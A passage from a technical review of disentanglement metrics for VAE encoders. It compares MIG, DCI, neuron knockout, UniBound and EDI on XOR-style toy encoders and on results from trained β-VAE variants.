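| MIG-sup, without apparently empty neurons | 1 | 1 |
| Modularity, without apparently empty neurons | 1 | 1 |

In the smaller encoder, shape still has a gap of 1, but colour has a gap of 0 because neither neuron reveals it alone, so MIG detects the fault. Tokui and Sato observe that most metrics respond correctly when a factor has no neuron of its own in this way. MIG-sup and the modularity score are exceptions because they use the table's columns, which show only a clean shape neuron and one that appears empty.

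D again depends on the probe. If a nonlinear probe relies equally on both neurons for colour, D is 0.31. A lasso would find nothing that predicts colour, so it would give both neurons zero importance for it and D would stay at 1.

MIG's low score also doesn't show whether colour is spread over several neurons or lost. The gap for colour would be 0 if neuron 3 were noise and the encoder had lost colour. Informativeness can separate the two cases if the probe is nonlinear, since the probe would predict colour with 100% accuracy in the first case and 50% in the second.

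Ehrlich and colleagues' measure distinguishes a spread copy from a jointly held factor in much the same way as MIG. It calculates how many neurons must be read together, on average, to obtain a piece of information, using the smallest sufficient group for each piece. If colour is available from neuron 1 or from neurons 2 and 3 together, colour counts as needing one neuron, whereas a factor available only from a pair counts as needing two. For one bit stored as the XOR of two neurons with eight activity levels each, the measure gives 1.89. Ehrlich and colleagues attribute the shortfall from 2 to their definition of redundancy.

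The neurons' statistical independence also differs between the two cases. Mahon and colleagues criticise recent training methods for treating pairwise independence as full independence. In the XOR encoder, any two neurons are independent, but the three together are not, because any two determine the third. The total correlation, which is the sum of the neurons' entropies minus their joint entropy, is 3 − 2 = 1 bit. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, so the criticism does not apply to their stated objective, although they have to estimate total correlation during training. If only neurons 2 and 3 remain, total correlation is 0. Ver Steeg and colleagues use XOR to show that completely independent neurons can jointly hold a factor that none of them holds alone.

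A factor stored only across several neurons is easy to confuse with one that is also stored in a single neuron. Joshi and colleagues define a distributed encoder as one whose factors can be recovered only from several neurons together. Their example stores the voltage V of a circuit in two neurons, a1 and a2, with V = √(a1² + a2²). But the example's list of neurons also includes V itself, so a1 and a2 together hold a second copy of V.

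They add that neither a1 nor a2 alone predicts V, which is not quite true, because if a1 is 3, V must be at least 3. In Mahon and colleagues' continuous version of XOR, g = |z1 − z2| with both neurons between 0 and 1, each neuron also carries some information about g. When z1 is 0.5, for example, g cannot exceed 0.5. If both neurons are uniformly distributed, each carries about 0.22 bits of information about g. Angles avoid this problem. If z1 is a completely random angle and z2 is the object's orientation minus z1, wrapped around at 360 degrees, neither neuron alone carries any information about the orientation, but their sum gives it exactly.

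### A rotated copy

Information can also spread over several neurons in simpler ways than XOR. Tokui and Sato describe a representation with two halves. In the first half, each neuron encodes one factor. The second half contains the same values after a rotation, so each of its neurons mixes many factors. Undoing the rotation recovers every factor from the second half, but no single neuron there carries much information about any of them.

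The more factors are blended together, the less information each neuron carries about any one of them. If the factors are independent, normally distributed and equally mixed, one rotated neuron carries 0.5 bits about each of two factors, 0.21 bits about each of four and 0.05 bits about each of sixteen. MIG subtracts the information in just one of these neurons, so its penalty shrinks as the copy spreads over more of them.

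A linear probe can undo a rotation, unlike an XOR, but a lasso still ignores the rotated copy because using it would increase the penalty. With four equally mixed factors, the lasso can predict a factor perfectly either by giving the factor's own neuron a weight of 1 or by giving each of the four rotated neurons a weight of 0.5 or −0.5. The penalty is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the lasso uses the single neuron, and D and C are close to 1.

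The rotated copy does lower the modularity score. With equal mixing, each rotated neuron carries the same amount of information about every factor it mixes, so it scores 0. The unrotated neurons, which make up the other half, each score 1, so the average is 0.5. This penalty disappears if a researcher discards the rotated neurons for carrying so little information about any one factor.

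## How can a metric test for spread information?

Neuron knockout and UniBound both look for spread copies of a factor's information by testing all of the factor's other neurons together. Neuron knockout does this with trained probes, and UniBound uses mutual information.

### Neuron knockout

Mahon and colleagues took the idea for neuron knockout, or NK, from genetics, where researchers disable a gene and see which functions the organism loses. NK takes four steps:

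1. Match each factor to a neuron of its own, with the same one-to-one matching that SNC uses.
2. Train a small neural network to predict the factor from all the neurons, and measure its accuracy.
3. Remove the matched neuron, train a new network on the remaining neurons, and measure its accuracy.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

The encoder's score is the average over its factors. A large fall in accuracy means that the remaining neurons cannot replace the one that was removed.

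In the XOR encoder, where neuron 3 holds colour XOR shape, a network can predict colour with 100% accuracy from all three neurons or from neurons 2 and 3 alone. NK is therefore 0 for colour and, by the same reasoning, for shape, although MIG is 1.

Removing the colour neuron from the perfect two-neuron encoder lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. Adjusted for chance, as in SNC, accuracy falls from 1 to 0, so NK is 1. The examples in this section use adjusted accuracy. The accuracies that Mahon and colleagues list for trained models look unadjusted, since one failed probe scores 3% on a position with 32 values and 33% on three shapes, which is what guessing would give. Without the adjustment, NK can reach at most 50 percentage points for a factor with two values but 97 points for one with 32.

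An encoder whose neurons are all noise also has an NK of 0, because there is no accuracy to lose. The accuracy from all the neurons distinguishes this encoder from one that spreads information over several neurons.

### UniBound

Tokui and Sato compute UniBound from mutual information:

UniBound = (1/K) Σ max [I(z; v) − I(all other neurons; v)]₊ / H(v)

For each factor v, the metric takes the largest difference across all neurons z. The subscript + means a negative difference counts as 0. In the XOR encoder, neuron 1 carries 1 bit about colour and the other two neurons jointly carry 1 bit, so the difference for neuron 1 is 0. For neurons 2 and 3, the difference is −1, which counts as 0. Shape gives the same result, so UniBound is 0.

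The name UniBound comes from partial information decomposition. The gap in mutual information equals the gap in unique information, so it cannot exceed the neuron's own unique information. UniBound is therefore a lower bound on the information about the factor that only that neuron contains, under any nonnegative definition of unique information.

A UniBound score of 0 does not always mean that a neuron holds no unique information. When two neurons each hold one binary digit of a four-valued colour, UniBound is 0, but Tokui and Sato's upper bound on unique information is 1 bit. For the XOR encoder, the upper bound is also 0, so neither neuron holds any unique information.

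### An index that is only partly joint

The exclusivity disentanglement index, or EDI, of Julka and colleagues also uses joint information, but in a different place. It fills the table of factors and neurons with a ratio called impact intensity:

R(z; v) = I(z; v) / I(all neurons; v)

The exclusivity of a row or column is its largest entry minus the root mean square of the other entries. EDI's compactness score is the average exclusivity of the rows. To compute modularity, EDI adds the exclusivity of each neuron's column to the total for that neuron's main factor, caps each factor's total at 1, and averages the totals over all factors. Explicitness is the joint information about a factor divided by the factor's entropy.

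The neurons of the XOR encoder together carry 1 bit about colour, so the ratios for colour are 1, 0 and 0. For shape they are 0, 1 and 0. Compactness, modularity and explicitness are all 1, and EDI misses the second copy. The joint information in the denominator lowers the ratio only if the whole group carries more information than the best neuron. In the XOR encoder, the other two neurons together repeat what the best neuron holds, and the numerator measures only one neuron at a time.

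The denominator does help when neuron 1 is missing and only neurons 2 and 3 determine colour. Both ratios for colour are then 0 while explicitness is 1, so the scores show that colour is encoded, but not in any single neuron.

Julka and colleagues use artificial encoders to support EDI. When two factors shared a neuron, EDI's modularity score was 0.43, compared with 0.57 for D and 0.75 for Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score. They consider EDI's lower score better calibrated. However, the formulas give these three values when two of three factors share one neuron and the third has its own clean neuron. Half of this encoder's neurons are modular, so it isn't obvious that the lowest score is the most accurate. EDI has a clearer advantage under noise. As noise increased, its modularity and compactness scores stayed more stable than DCI's, because noise lowers both the numerator and the denominator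 of EDI's scores.

### Removing a neuron or comparing it with the rest

NK and UniBound agree on the XOR encoder but not on some others. This table applies them to encoders for coloured shapes:

| Encoder | MIG | UniBound | NK | EDI compactness | EDI modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each factor | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR encoder, with all three neurons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
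| XOR encoder without neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both factors in one neuron, plus a noise neuron | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Two identical neurons for each factor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 1 |

NK is too high in the third row. Colour is matched to neuron 3, and removing that neuron destroys all knowledge of colour, so the fall in accuracy is as large as it can be. But neuron 3 does not reveal colour by itself either. In terms of partial information decomposition, the two scores measure different things:

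information in all neurons − information in the others = unique + synergistic information

information in one neuron − information in the others = the neuron's unique information − the others' unique information

NK is the accuracy version of the first line, so synergy raises the encoder's score. SNC corrects this by testing the matched neuron alone, which gives a score of 0.5 here. Mahon and colleagues report both scores, and a high NK is hard to interpret unless SNC is also high.

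UniBound is too high in the fourth row because it can match two factors to the same neuron. Tokui and Sato acknowledge this and leave a remedy to future work. They consider the effect negligible in their experiments, because the overall score was already low whenever a neuron was matched twice. NK uses the one-to-one matching and gives only half the maximum score.

With two neurons, UniBound always equals MIG, because the "other neurons" are a single neuron. It therefore has the same dip as MIG in the example where neuron 1 predicts colour and shape with 75% accuracy and neuron 2 improves from noise. NK stays at 0.25 until neuron 2 predicts shape with more than 75% accuracy, because until then neuron 1 alone predicts shape as well as both neurons together. NK then rises to 0.5.

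UniBound and NK also use different scales. If neuron 3 of the XOR encoder is wrong 10% of the time, the second copy predicts each factor with 90% accuracy and carries 0.53 bits about it. UniBound is then 0.47, while NK is 0.2.

### Adding entanglement on purpose

Tokui and Sato tested UniBound by taking an encoder that separates the factors well and entangling it by a controlled amount. They call such a change an entanglement attack. If z is the list of L neuron values, the redundancy attack appends a rotated and noisy copy:

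z_red = (z, αUz + ε)

Here ε is a list of L independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and α sets how strongly the copy stands out from this noise. U is a matrix that mixes the neurons without losing information:

U = I − (2/L) J

where I is the identity matrix and J is filled with ones. With five neurons, each appended neuron contains 0.6 times one original neuron, minus 0.4 times each of the other four. At α = 0, the attack only adds noise neurons.

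The synergy attack hides the original values instead:

z_syn = (z + αUε, ε)

The original neurons now include added noise, and the appended neurons hold that noise. Given all the neurons, we can subtract the noise and recover z exactly, but when α is large, no single neuron contains much information about a factor.

For a toy model, Tokui and Sato derive the scores exactly. It has five independent, normally distributed factors with a variance of 1, and each neuron equals one factor plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their formulas give these values:

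| α | MIG after redundancy attack | UniBound after redundancy attack | Both scores after synergy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 0.84 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.47 | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Limit | 1.47 | 0 | 0 |

The scores can exceed 1 because a continuous factor's entropy, unlike a discrete factor's, does not limit how much information a neuron can carry about the factor.

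The redundancy attack eventually duplicates all the information in the original neurons, and UniBound falls to 0. MIG loses only a tenth of its value because it subtracts the information in a single appended neuron, where the factor accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the variance that comes from the original neurons. Both metrics respond correctly to the synergy attack, but NK would not respond to it. Once a factor's matched neuron is removed, the remaining neurons carry no information about that factor, so accuracy falls as much as before.

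This choice of U makes the redundancy attack easier for MIG to detect in larger encoders, because each appended neuron becomes closer to a copy of one original neuron. With 16 factors, MIG would fall to 1.13, while a rotation that mixed all 16 equally would lower it only to 1.60.

Tokui and Sato also applied the redundancy attack to their best trained β-VAE and β-TCVAE encoders on dSprites and 3dshapes, doubling each encoder's six neurons to twelve. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE metrics did not detect the copy. MIG fell slightly, by less than the differences between training methods, and UniBound fell sharply. This confirms that UniBound works on the irregular representations of real encoders. Because the experimenters inserted the copy, this result is not evidence that training produces such copies.

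### How strong does the probe have to be?

NK depends on the network that predicts the factor. The XOR encoder would have an NK of 1 with a linear probe, which cannot compute XOR. Mahon and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of 256 units and train it for 75 passes through the data. Such a network can represent XOR, but it may fail to learn a more complicated relationship, which would make NK too high.

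The nonlinear probe of Joshi and colleagues could not recover a factor that depended jointly on two others, as voltage does in their circuit example. Their experiments used 1,000 samples by default, 800 of them for training. The probe might have found the relationship with more data or a larger network, but a researcher who sees only the low accuracy cannot tell whether the information is absent or the probe is too weak.

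The first of NK's two networks can also fail. One set of results for PartedVAE, a VAE variant trained here with some labels, lists 33% accuracy in predicting shape from all the neurons, but 73% after the shape neuron is removed. Removing a neuron cannot add information, so either the first network failed to train or the two figures come from different encoders.

However, a stronger probe is not always better. Suppose neuron 2 equals shape + 0.001 × colour. Its four values are all different, so a precise enough probe can read colour from it without error. NK for colour would then be 0, even though most people would call this encoder nearly disentangled. A weaker probe would probably miss such a small difference and give an NK close to 1.

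UniBound has the same difficulty if it uses exact neuron values. The spread that a VAE gives each neuron can solve this. If the spread of neuron 2 is 0.1, a shift of 0.001 carries almost no information because it is much smaller than the noise. Tokui and Sato compute UniBound from random draws, which avoids the difficulty for a VAE but not for an encoder that outputs single values.

### Estimating the information in many neurons

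Mutual information is easy to estimate for one neuron by sorting its values into bins, but this does not work for many neurons at once. If an encoder has ten neurons, UniBound requires the joint information in nine of them. With 20 bins each, nine neurons have 20⁹ combinations, about 512 billion, while dSprites has only 737,280 images. Even if the nine neurons were pure noise, nearly every image would fall into its own combination. That combination would identify the image and therefore all its factors, so the nine neurons would appear to contain all the information about them, and UniBound would be 0 for any encoder.

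Tokui and Sato avoid binning by using the encoder's known distribution for each image. They draw 10,000 samples and compare each sample's probability under all the images with its probability under the images that share a factor value. Scores from repeated evaluations of one model differed much less than scores from models trained with different random seeds. But the method needs discrete factors, labels for every image and an encoder with a known distribution. It is also slow, requiring about 7.4 billion probability calculations for dSprites.

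When the distribution is unknown, one has to estimate the joint information from samples. Julka and colleagues use MINE, which trains a small neural network to maximize a lower bound on the mutual information. Most of the metrics they tested stabilized at around 10,000 samples, but EDI's explicitness, the component that measures joint information directly, needed more. Using MINE would also make UniBound depend on a trained network, as NK does. If the network underestimated the information in the other neurons, UniBound would be too high.

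Researchers are still looking for better estimators. *Evaluating the Efficiency of Latent Spaces via the Coupling-Matrix* (2025) describes mutual information as notoriously difficult to estimate in high dimensions and replaces it with a redundancy index based on distances between distributions. *DIPHINE* (2026) introduces a diffusion-based estimator for a method related to partial information decomposition.

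Recent evaluations mostly use the older scores. The 2026 stress tests by Joshi and colleagues include MIG, D and T-MEX but not NK, UniBound or EDI. *LatentVerse* (2026), a toolkit for representations that combine several kinds of data, reports DCI, MIG and SAP, along with the total correlation of the whole representation. Total correlation detects the dependence in the XOR encoder, but it would still be 1 bit if neuron 3 simply copied colour, and it does not show which factor the neurons share.

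### A harmless copy or a harmful mixture?

NK and UniBound also cannot distinguish these two kinds of redundancy. Both metrics are 0 for the XOR encoder and for the encoder with two identical neurons per factor. The second encoder satisfies weak disentanglement because each neuron still encodes only one factor. In the XOR encoder, neuron 3 changes whenever either colour or shape changes.

A metric that penalizes spread information can give a very low score to a factor that naturally needs two neurons. An encoder might store an object's direction as a sine and a cosine, since a single number would have to jump somewhere on the circle. Joshi and colleagues tested this arrangement and found that D was close to 1, because each neuron carried information about only one factor. UniBound would be 0, because the sine and cosine carry equal amounts of information about the direction. With 40 equally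 spaced directions, the cosine alone usually leaves two possible directions, so NK would be about 0.49.

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) scores each neuron by dividing its largest mutual information with any one factor by the sum of its mutual information with all the factors. Identical neurons that encode only the same factor each score 1, so the score doesn't penalize copies. Neuron 3 of the XOR encoder carries no information about either factor alone, so its ratio is 0/0.

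A better option for this purpose is minimality, which Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, define as the share of a neuron's information that concerns its main factor:

minimality(z) = max over v of I(z; v) / I(z; x)

where x is the image. An encoder with two identical neurons per factor has an average minimality of 1. In the XOR encoder, neuron 3 carries 1 bit about the image but none about colour or shape individually, so its minimality is 0 and the average is 0.67. A neuron that held only the lighting, which is not one of the two factors, would lower the average by the same amount. Minimality therefore shows that neuron 3 holds something besides a single factor, but not that it is a mixture of colour and shape.

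*Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) tests the same distinction on constructed encoders. It classifies the "redundancy" encoder as modular and the "duplicate" encoder as not modular. MIG and D are 1.00 for both, but the paper's own modularity scores are all 1.00 for "redundancy" and range from 0.06 to 0.67 for "duplicate".

### When the factors are correlated

If the factors are correlated, as the type and colour of fruit are, other neurons can predict a factor even though they do not encode it. Suppose colour and shape agree in 90% of images, so most squares are blue and most circles yellow. The perfect two-neuron encoder still has one neuron for each factor, but the shape neuron now predicts colour with 90% accuracy, which amounts to 0.53 bits of information about colour. UniBound falls from 1 to 0.47 and NK from 1 to 0.2. The XOR encoder with a noisy third neuron gets the same scores, but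 it does contain a second copy.

Almudévar and Ortega therefore replace the usual requirement. The other neurons may carry information about colour, as long as they add nothing to what the colour neuron already provides:

I(other neurons; colour | colour neuron) = 0

The perfect encoder passes this test however strongly the factors are correlated, but the XOR encoder passes too. Neuron 1 determines the colour, so neurons 2 and 3 add no information about it once neuron 1 is known. The test therefore accepts the kind of copy that NK and UniBound were meant to detect.

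Holding the other factors fixed would separate the two cases:

| Information in the other neurons about colour | Perfect encoder, correlated factors | XOR encoder, independent factors |
|---|---|---|
| Without conditions, as in UniBound | 0.53 | 1 |
| With the colour neuron known | 0 | 0 |
| With the shape known | 0 | 1 |

The last row extends the idea behind T-MEX from one neuron to a group. This extension is hard to estimate when there are many factors, because few images have the same values for all the other factors. In dSprites, fixing every factor except shape leaves groups of just three images.

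Researchers also disagree about how a score should respond to correlation between factors. Joshi and colleagues count any change in the score as an error if the encoder stays the same. Almudévar and Ortega expect the score of an imperfect encoder to rise as the factors become more dependent. They argue that when colour and shape nearly always go together, a neuron for fruit shape that also encodes some colour still carries mostly information about shape.

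They tested their scores on four artificial factors whose dependence they could adjust. Minimality reached 1 for a perfect encoder at every level of dependence, while MIG, SAP and the modularity score did not reach their maximum when dependence was strongest. At that level, however, their formula makes all four factors identical, so no encoder can hold one without holding the others. A score of 1 there is no longer evidence that the encoder separates the factors.

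Averaging over factors can also hide the effects of correlation. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) trained models on images in which two factors were correlated. Standard scores over all the factors showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger, even on uncorrelated test images. DCI showed that the models had entangled the two correlated factors when it was calculated for only those two. NK and UniBound are also averages over factors, so a second copy of one factor can be hard to notice unless researchers report each factor's score.

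## Do trained models show these faults?

Researchers built most of the encoders discussed so far to have a particular fault. Three studies published between 2021 and 2023 looked for the same faults in VAEs trained in the usual way. The studies found shared neurons and information spread over several neurons in many models, but only some of those models had misleadingly high scores.

### Two factors matched to one neuron

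Mahon and colleagues found trained encoders in which a single neuron carried the most information about two factors. Three of their examples are below, with neurons numbered from 0:

| Model and dataset | Factors with the same best neuron | Shared neuron | One-to-one matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-TCVAE, 3dshapes | size and object colour | 2 | size to 1, colour to 2 |
| β-VAE, 3dshapes | size and shape | 5 | size to 5, shape to 1 |
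| β-VAE, dSprites | orientation and shape | 7 | orientation to 7, shape to 3 |

Orientation and shape also share a neuron in two of their other examples on dSprites. This may be partly due to the images. A square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn, so a neuron that tracks the visible angle covers a different range of values for each shape and therefore carries some information about shape.

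These examples show that shared assignments occur, but not that they inflate scores. On 3dshapes, the average MIG was only 0.062 for the β-TCVAE and 0.063 for the β-VAE, so the metric did not make either model look disentangled. In Tokui and Sato's models, scores were also low when two factors shared a neuron, and no neuron was the best one for more than two factors. Mahon and colleagues write that such cases often occur in practice, but they give individual encoders as examples and do not count the cases.

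One-to-one matching can also assign a factor to a neuron that encodes it poorly. Across five β-TCVAEs trained on 3dshapes, the matched neuron predicted size with 25% accuracy on average (chance is 12.5%) and object colour with 23% (chance is 10%).

### One neuron compared with all of them

To look for information spread over several neurons, Mahon and colleagues trained six kinds of model on dSprites, 3dshapes and MPI3D, with five runs of each. The models were the β-VAE, β-TCVAE and FactorVAE; two versions of PartedVAE, one trained with labels and one without; and WeakDE, which learns from a small number of labelled images. PartedVAE uses a different penalty from the first three models to separate the factors.

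They measured how well one could predict each factor from its matched neuron (SNC), from all the neurons with a linear classifier, and from all the neurons with a neural network. They also measured how far the network's accuracy fell without the matched neuron (NK). These are the averages on 3dshapes, in per cent for the first three columns and percentage points for NK:

| Model | SNC | Linear classifier | Neural network | NK |
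|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 19.9 | 79.0 | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| β-TCVAE | 20.1 | 76.3 | 99.9 | 8.1 |
| FactorVAE | 16.9 | 65.2 | 98.1 | 16.8 |
| PartedVAE, no labels | 43.8 | 70.8 | 96.2 | 60.2 |
| PartedVAE, some labels | 68.3 | 65.4 | 88.9 | 41.8 |
| WeakDE | 15.4 | 73.3 | 99.8 | 2.5 |

Only SNC is adjusted for chance. Adjusting the β-VAE's linear accuracy the same way would lower it from 79% to 75%, so the adjustment explains little of the gap between the two scores. The β-VAE's individual runs give an adjusted SNC of about 16% instead of 19.9%, which widens the gap slightly.

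The β-VAE's neurons together identify almost every factor perfectly, and removing the matched neuron lowers average accuracy by only 8 points. Most of that drop comes from orientation, where accuracy falls from 99.7% to 65.6%. For shape and object colour, accuracy falls by less than one point. Mahon and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents most factors nonlinearly across many neurons.

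However, the gap between the linear classifier and the neural network is weak evidence for this, because a linear classifier can do badly even when one neuron holds the whole factor. In three of the PartedVAE runs without labels, the matched neuron alone identified orientation with over 99% accuracy, while the linear classifier reached only 76% to 78% using all the neurons, including that one.

A low SNC could also occur because the neuron holds the factor with a spacing that doesn't fit the bins, as in the earlier example of sizes coded as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. A neural network trained on the matched neuron alone would help to rule this out, but the comparison does not include one.

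NK avoids the problem with bins because both of its accuracies come from neural networks. A network can still identify floor colour with 97% accuracy from the β-VAE's neurons other than the matched one, so those neurons must contain information about it. But a low NK can result from a poor match instead of a spread copy. In the β-VAE example above, neuron 5 carries the most information about shape, but the matching assigns neuron 5 to size and neuron 1 to shape. Removing neuron 1 leaves neuron 5 in place. Accuracy for shape could then stay high because shape and size share neuron 5, even if no group of neurons holds a second copy of shape.

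### The contrast with PartedVAE

PartedVAE comes much closer to strong disentanglement on 3dshapes. Without labels, its NK is 60 points. The maximum is about 88, because guessing gives an average accuracy of 12%. In its best run, a single neuron identified floor colour with 99.9% accuracy and another identified shape with 97.5%.

On this dataset, PartedVAE scores higher than the β-VAE on the older metrics as well as on SNC and NK. Without labels, its MIG is 0.28 and its D is 0.84, compared with 0.06 and 0.42 for the β-VAE. It has no such advantage on the other datasets. Its SNC on dSprites is 16.1%, compared with 24.8% for the β-VAE, and its NK on MPI3D is 9.5 points, compared with 19.8.

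The PartedVAE averages also contain errors. One of the five rows of single-neuron accuracies on 3dshapes is identical to a row of dSprites results, and a second row seems to be misplaced. The other three runs have an average SNC of about 63%, not the reported 43.8%. Two pairs of runs have identical accuracies after the matched neuron is removed, so the NK of 60.2 is based on only three distinct sets of results. In all three, the accuracy for shape is between 13% and 18%, although guessing would give 25%.

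These numbers are from the 2023 version of the paper. Mahon and colleagues published a journal version in 2024, and in its abstract they again state that situations like their constructed examples occur in practice.

### Differences between factors

Averages over factors hide large differences. These average accuracies come from the run-by-run results on dSprites. They are percentages and are not adjusted for chance. "Others" means all the neurons except the matched one.

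| Factor | Guessing | β-VAE: matched / others / all | β-TCVAE: matched / others / all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 3 | 34 / 19 / 91 | 72 / 27 / 81 |
| Vertical position | 3 | 36 / 21 / 92 | 68 / 33 / 85 |
| Size | 17 | 40 / 60 / 99 | 44 / 78 / 99 |
| Orientation | 2.5 | 7 / 49 / 65 | 12 / 38 / 67 |
| Shape | 33 | 50 / 99 / 100 | 50 / 99 / 100 |

The β-TCVAE encodes position mostly in one neuron for each direction. The matched neuron alone is nearly as accurate as the whole representation, and the other neurons are much less accurate. In the β-VAE, neither the matched neuron nor the others predict position well, but together they are over 90% accurate. This suggests synergy, although poorly placed bins could also lower the matched neuron's measured accuracy. For shape, the matched neuron adds almost nothing in either model, because the other neurons already identify it with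 99% accuracy.

### Redundancy and synergy

Tokui and Sato measured redundancy and synergy directly in four kinds of model they trained: a β-VAE, a FactorVAE, a β-TCVAE and a JointVAE, which has one categorical neuron alongside the continuous ones. Each model had six neurons and was trained with eight random seeds on both dSprites and 3dshapes. For each metric, they kept the best half of the runs, so their results describe the more successful models.

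For every factor, they compared one neuron with all the others and calculated upper and lower bounds on the unique, redundant and synergistic information. They called a factor disentangled if the lower bound on unique information was above the upper bounds on the other two. If not, they called it redundant or synergistic when one of those two kinds of information clearly exceeded the other. On dSprites, this gave:

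| Factor | β-VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | unclear | redundant | unclear |
| Size | synergistic | redundant | disentangled |
| Orientation | synergistic | unclear | synergistic |
| Horizontal and vertical position | synergistic | redundant | disentangled |

On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than the β-VAE, but its UniBound was low. MIG did not detect much of the redundancy, as with the constructed encoders that had a second copy of the information spread over several neurons, and here that changed which model looked better.

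The synergy in the β-VAE is a different matter, because MIG is already low for factors that neurons hold only jointly.

Tokui and Sato suspect that FactorVAE's redundancy comes from its training, which uses a second network to estimate the total correlation between neurons. They think this network detected dependence between pairs of neurons but missed dependence among larger groups.

They also suggest why orientation is hard to disentangle. The creators of dSprites chose arbitrarily which way up each shape is at 0 degrees. A neuron that tracks the visible tilt may therefore reveal the labelled orientation only when the shape is also known, which would make the information synergistic.

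JointVAE encoded every factor redundantly on both datasets, but this may be due to one of its settings. Its training objective pushes the neurons to carry a fixed amount of information about each image. On dSprites, this amount was about 41 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), and the total correlation between neurons was 25 nats. When Tokui and Sato lowered the target amount, the redundancy fell.

### Where the two studies agree

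The two studies used separately trained models and different measurements, but their results for position on dSprites agree. Tokui and Sato found position disentangled in the β-TCVAE and synergistic in the β-VAE, which fits the accuracies from Mahon and colleagues. For orientation, the β-TCVAE's accuracies were 12% from the matched neuron, 38% from the other neurons and 67% from all neurons together, which also fits Tokui and Sato's finding of synergy.

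The two studies disagree on floor colour in 3dshapes. Tokui and Sato found it disentangled in the β-VAE, but in Mahon and colleagues' β-VAEs, a neural network could identify it from the other neurons with 97% accuracy. The models may encode floor colour differently, since they had different numbers of neurons and different training settings. The disagreement could also come from the measurements. The noise in Tokui and Sato's random draws hid faint traces of a factor. If Mahon and colleagues used the means instead, their network could have read traces too faint to affect the decoder.

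The redundancy in FactorVAE is harder to dismiss as a faint trace, because Tokui and Sato found it despite the noise.

### A nearly perfect DCI score for spread information

The clearest case of a misleadingly high score comes from synthetic speech. In 2023, Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues trained a β-TCVAE with eight neurons on artificial vowels (*An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice*). The five factors were pitch, the rate at which it fades, and three formants (the resonant frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another).

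DCI's predictors for the first, second and third formants placed 99%, 100% and 98% of their importance on a single neuron, different for each formant. In latent traversals, changing one of these neurons also moved only its own formant. Pitch and fade rate were less well separated.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the most important neuron for each factor, trained a new predictor on the rest, and repeated this until one neuron remained. They call the procedure latent decimation. Its first step resembles NK but chooses the neuron by DCI importance. The remaining neurons could still predict the formants fairly accurately, so they contained information that the near-perfect importance scores did not reflect. The original predictor did not need this information, and the decoder apparently did not use it either.

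The table of mutual information, which treats each neuron separately, shows little of this. The best neuron for the first formant carried 79% of the formant's entropy and the second-best carried 14%, so MIG's gap for this formant is 0.65. The gaps for the other two are 0.78 and 0.63.

Zhang and colleagues propose MIDCI, which replaces DCI's importances with mutual information divided by each factor's entropy. For the first formant, this lowers completeness from above 0.95 to about 0.51. Unlike DCI, MIDCI doesn't depend on which neurons a predictor uses, but it still measures one neuron at a time. The XOR encoder with a second copy of each factor would therefore get a perfect MIDCI score.

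They report broadly similar results for other models and for standard image datasets, but give detailed results only for speech. The traversals are also consistent with the other neurons holding only faint traces of the information, which a predictor could read but the decoder ignored.

### Newer measurements

Recent work on the same image datasets still relies on scores that test neurons one at a time. In *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, Vu, Wan and Wei (2026) study why MIG and SAP tend to peak at a moderate β and collapse as β rises further. For a simplified linear VAE, they prove that training with any β above 1 leads to neurons that carry no information about the factors.

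At high β, a low MIG may therefore mean that the encoder has lost the factors. In contrast, a neural network could still recover them from Mahon and colleagues' β-VAE on 3dshapes.

Vu and colleagues add a reconstruction penalty that widens the range of β over which MIG and SAP do not collapse on dSprites, 3dshapes and MPI3D. They also use a third score, which divides the factors into groups, assigns each group to a neuron and adds up the mutual information. The formula as written allows a group to contain several factors, so a single neuron that held every factor could still get the maximum score.

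*LatentVerse* includes a removal test, which deletes the most important neurons and measures how much performance drops. Removing half of them lowered performance from 0.62 to 0.19 on a compact representation, but this result came from a controlled dataset built to check the tool, not from a newly trained encoder.

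## Do the corrected scores predict performance better?

A new score can disagree with the old ones without being more useful, so Mahon and colleagues check SNC and NK against a task that should be easier for a disentangled encoder. The task tests compositional generalisation, the ability to represent a familiar shape and a familiar size in a combination the encoder never saw during training.

### Classifying a withheld combination

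The test has five steps:

1. Pick one shape and one size at random, such as square and smallest.
2. Set aside every image that has both values.
3. Train the encoder on the remaining images, which still include small hearts and large squares.
4. Encode all the images.
5. Train a classifier to predict the factors from the encoded training images, then test it on the images set aside in step 2.

Mahon and colleagues repeated this for five combinations on dSprites, six on MPI3D and eight on 3dshapes. Each combination needs newly trained encoders, so they trained several hundred VAEs.

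The coloured shapes show how entanglement can cause a failure. Suppose the training images include blue squares, yellow squares and blue circles, but no yellow circles. With the perfect two-neuron encoder, a linear classifier can recognise yellow by checking whether neuron 1 is above 0.5, which also works for yellow circles. The XOR encoder adds a third neuron, colour XOR shape. The linear classifier that separates the training images by the widest margin now uses all three neurons:

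score = neuron 1 − 0.5 × neuron 2 + 0.5 × neuron 3

The color classifier labels an object yellow if its score is above 0.75. Yellow squares score 1.5, while blue squares and blue circles score 0. Yellow circles score 0.5, so the classifier mislabels them as blue. The shape classifier mislabels them as squares. MIG and SNC are both 1 for this encoder, whereas NK is 0.

The trained models also did badly. These are the accuracies on 3dshapes in per cent, adjusted so that guessing scores 0:

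| Model | Withheld: shape | Withheld: size | Withheld: both | Random split: shape | Random split: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
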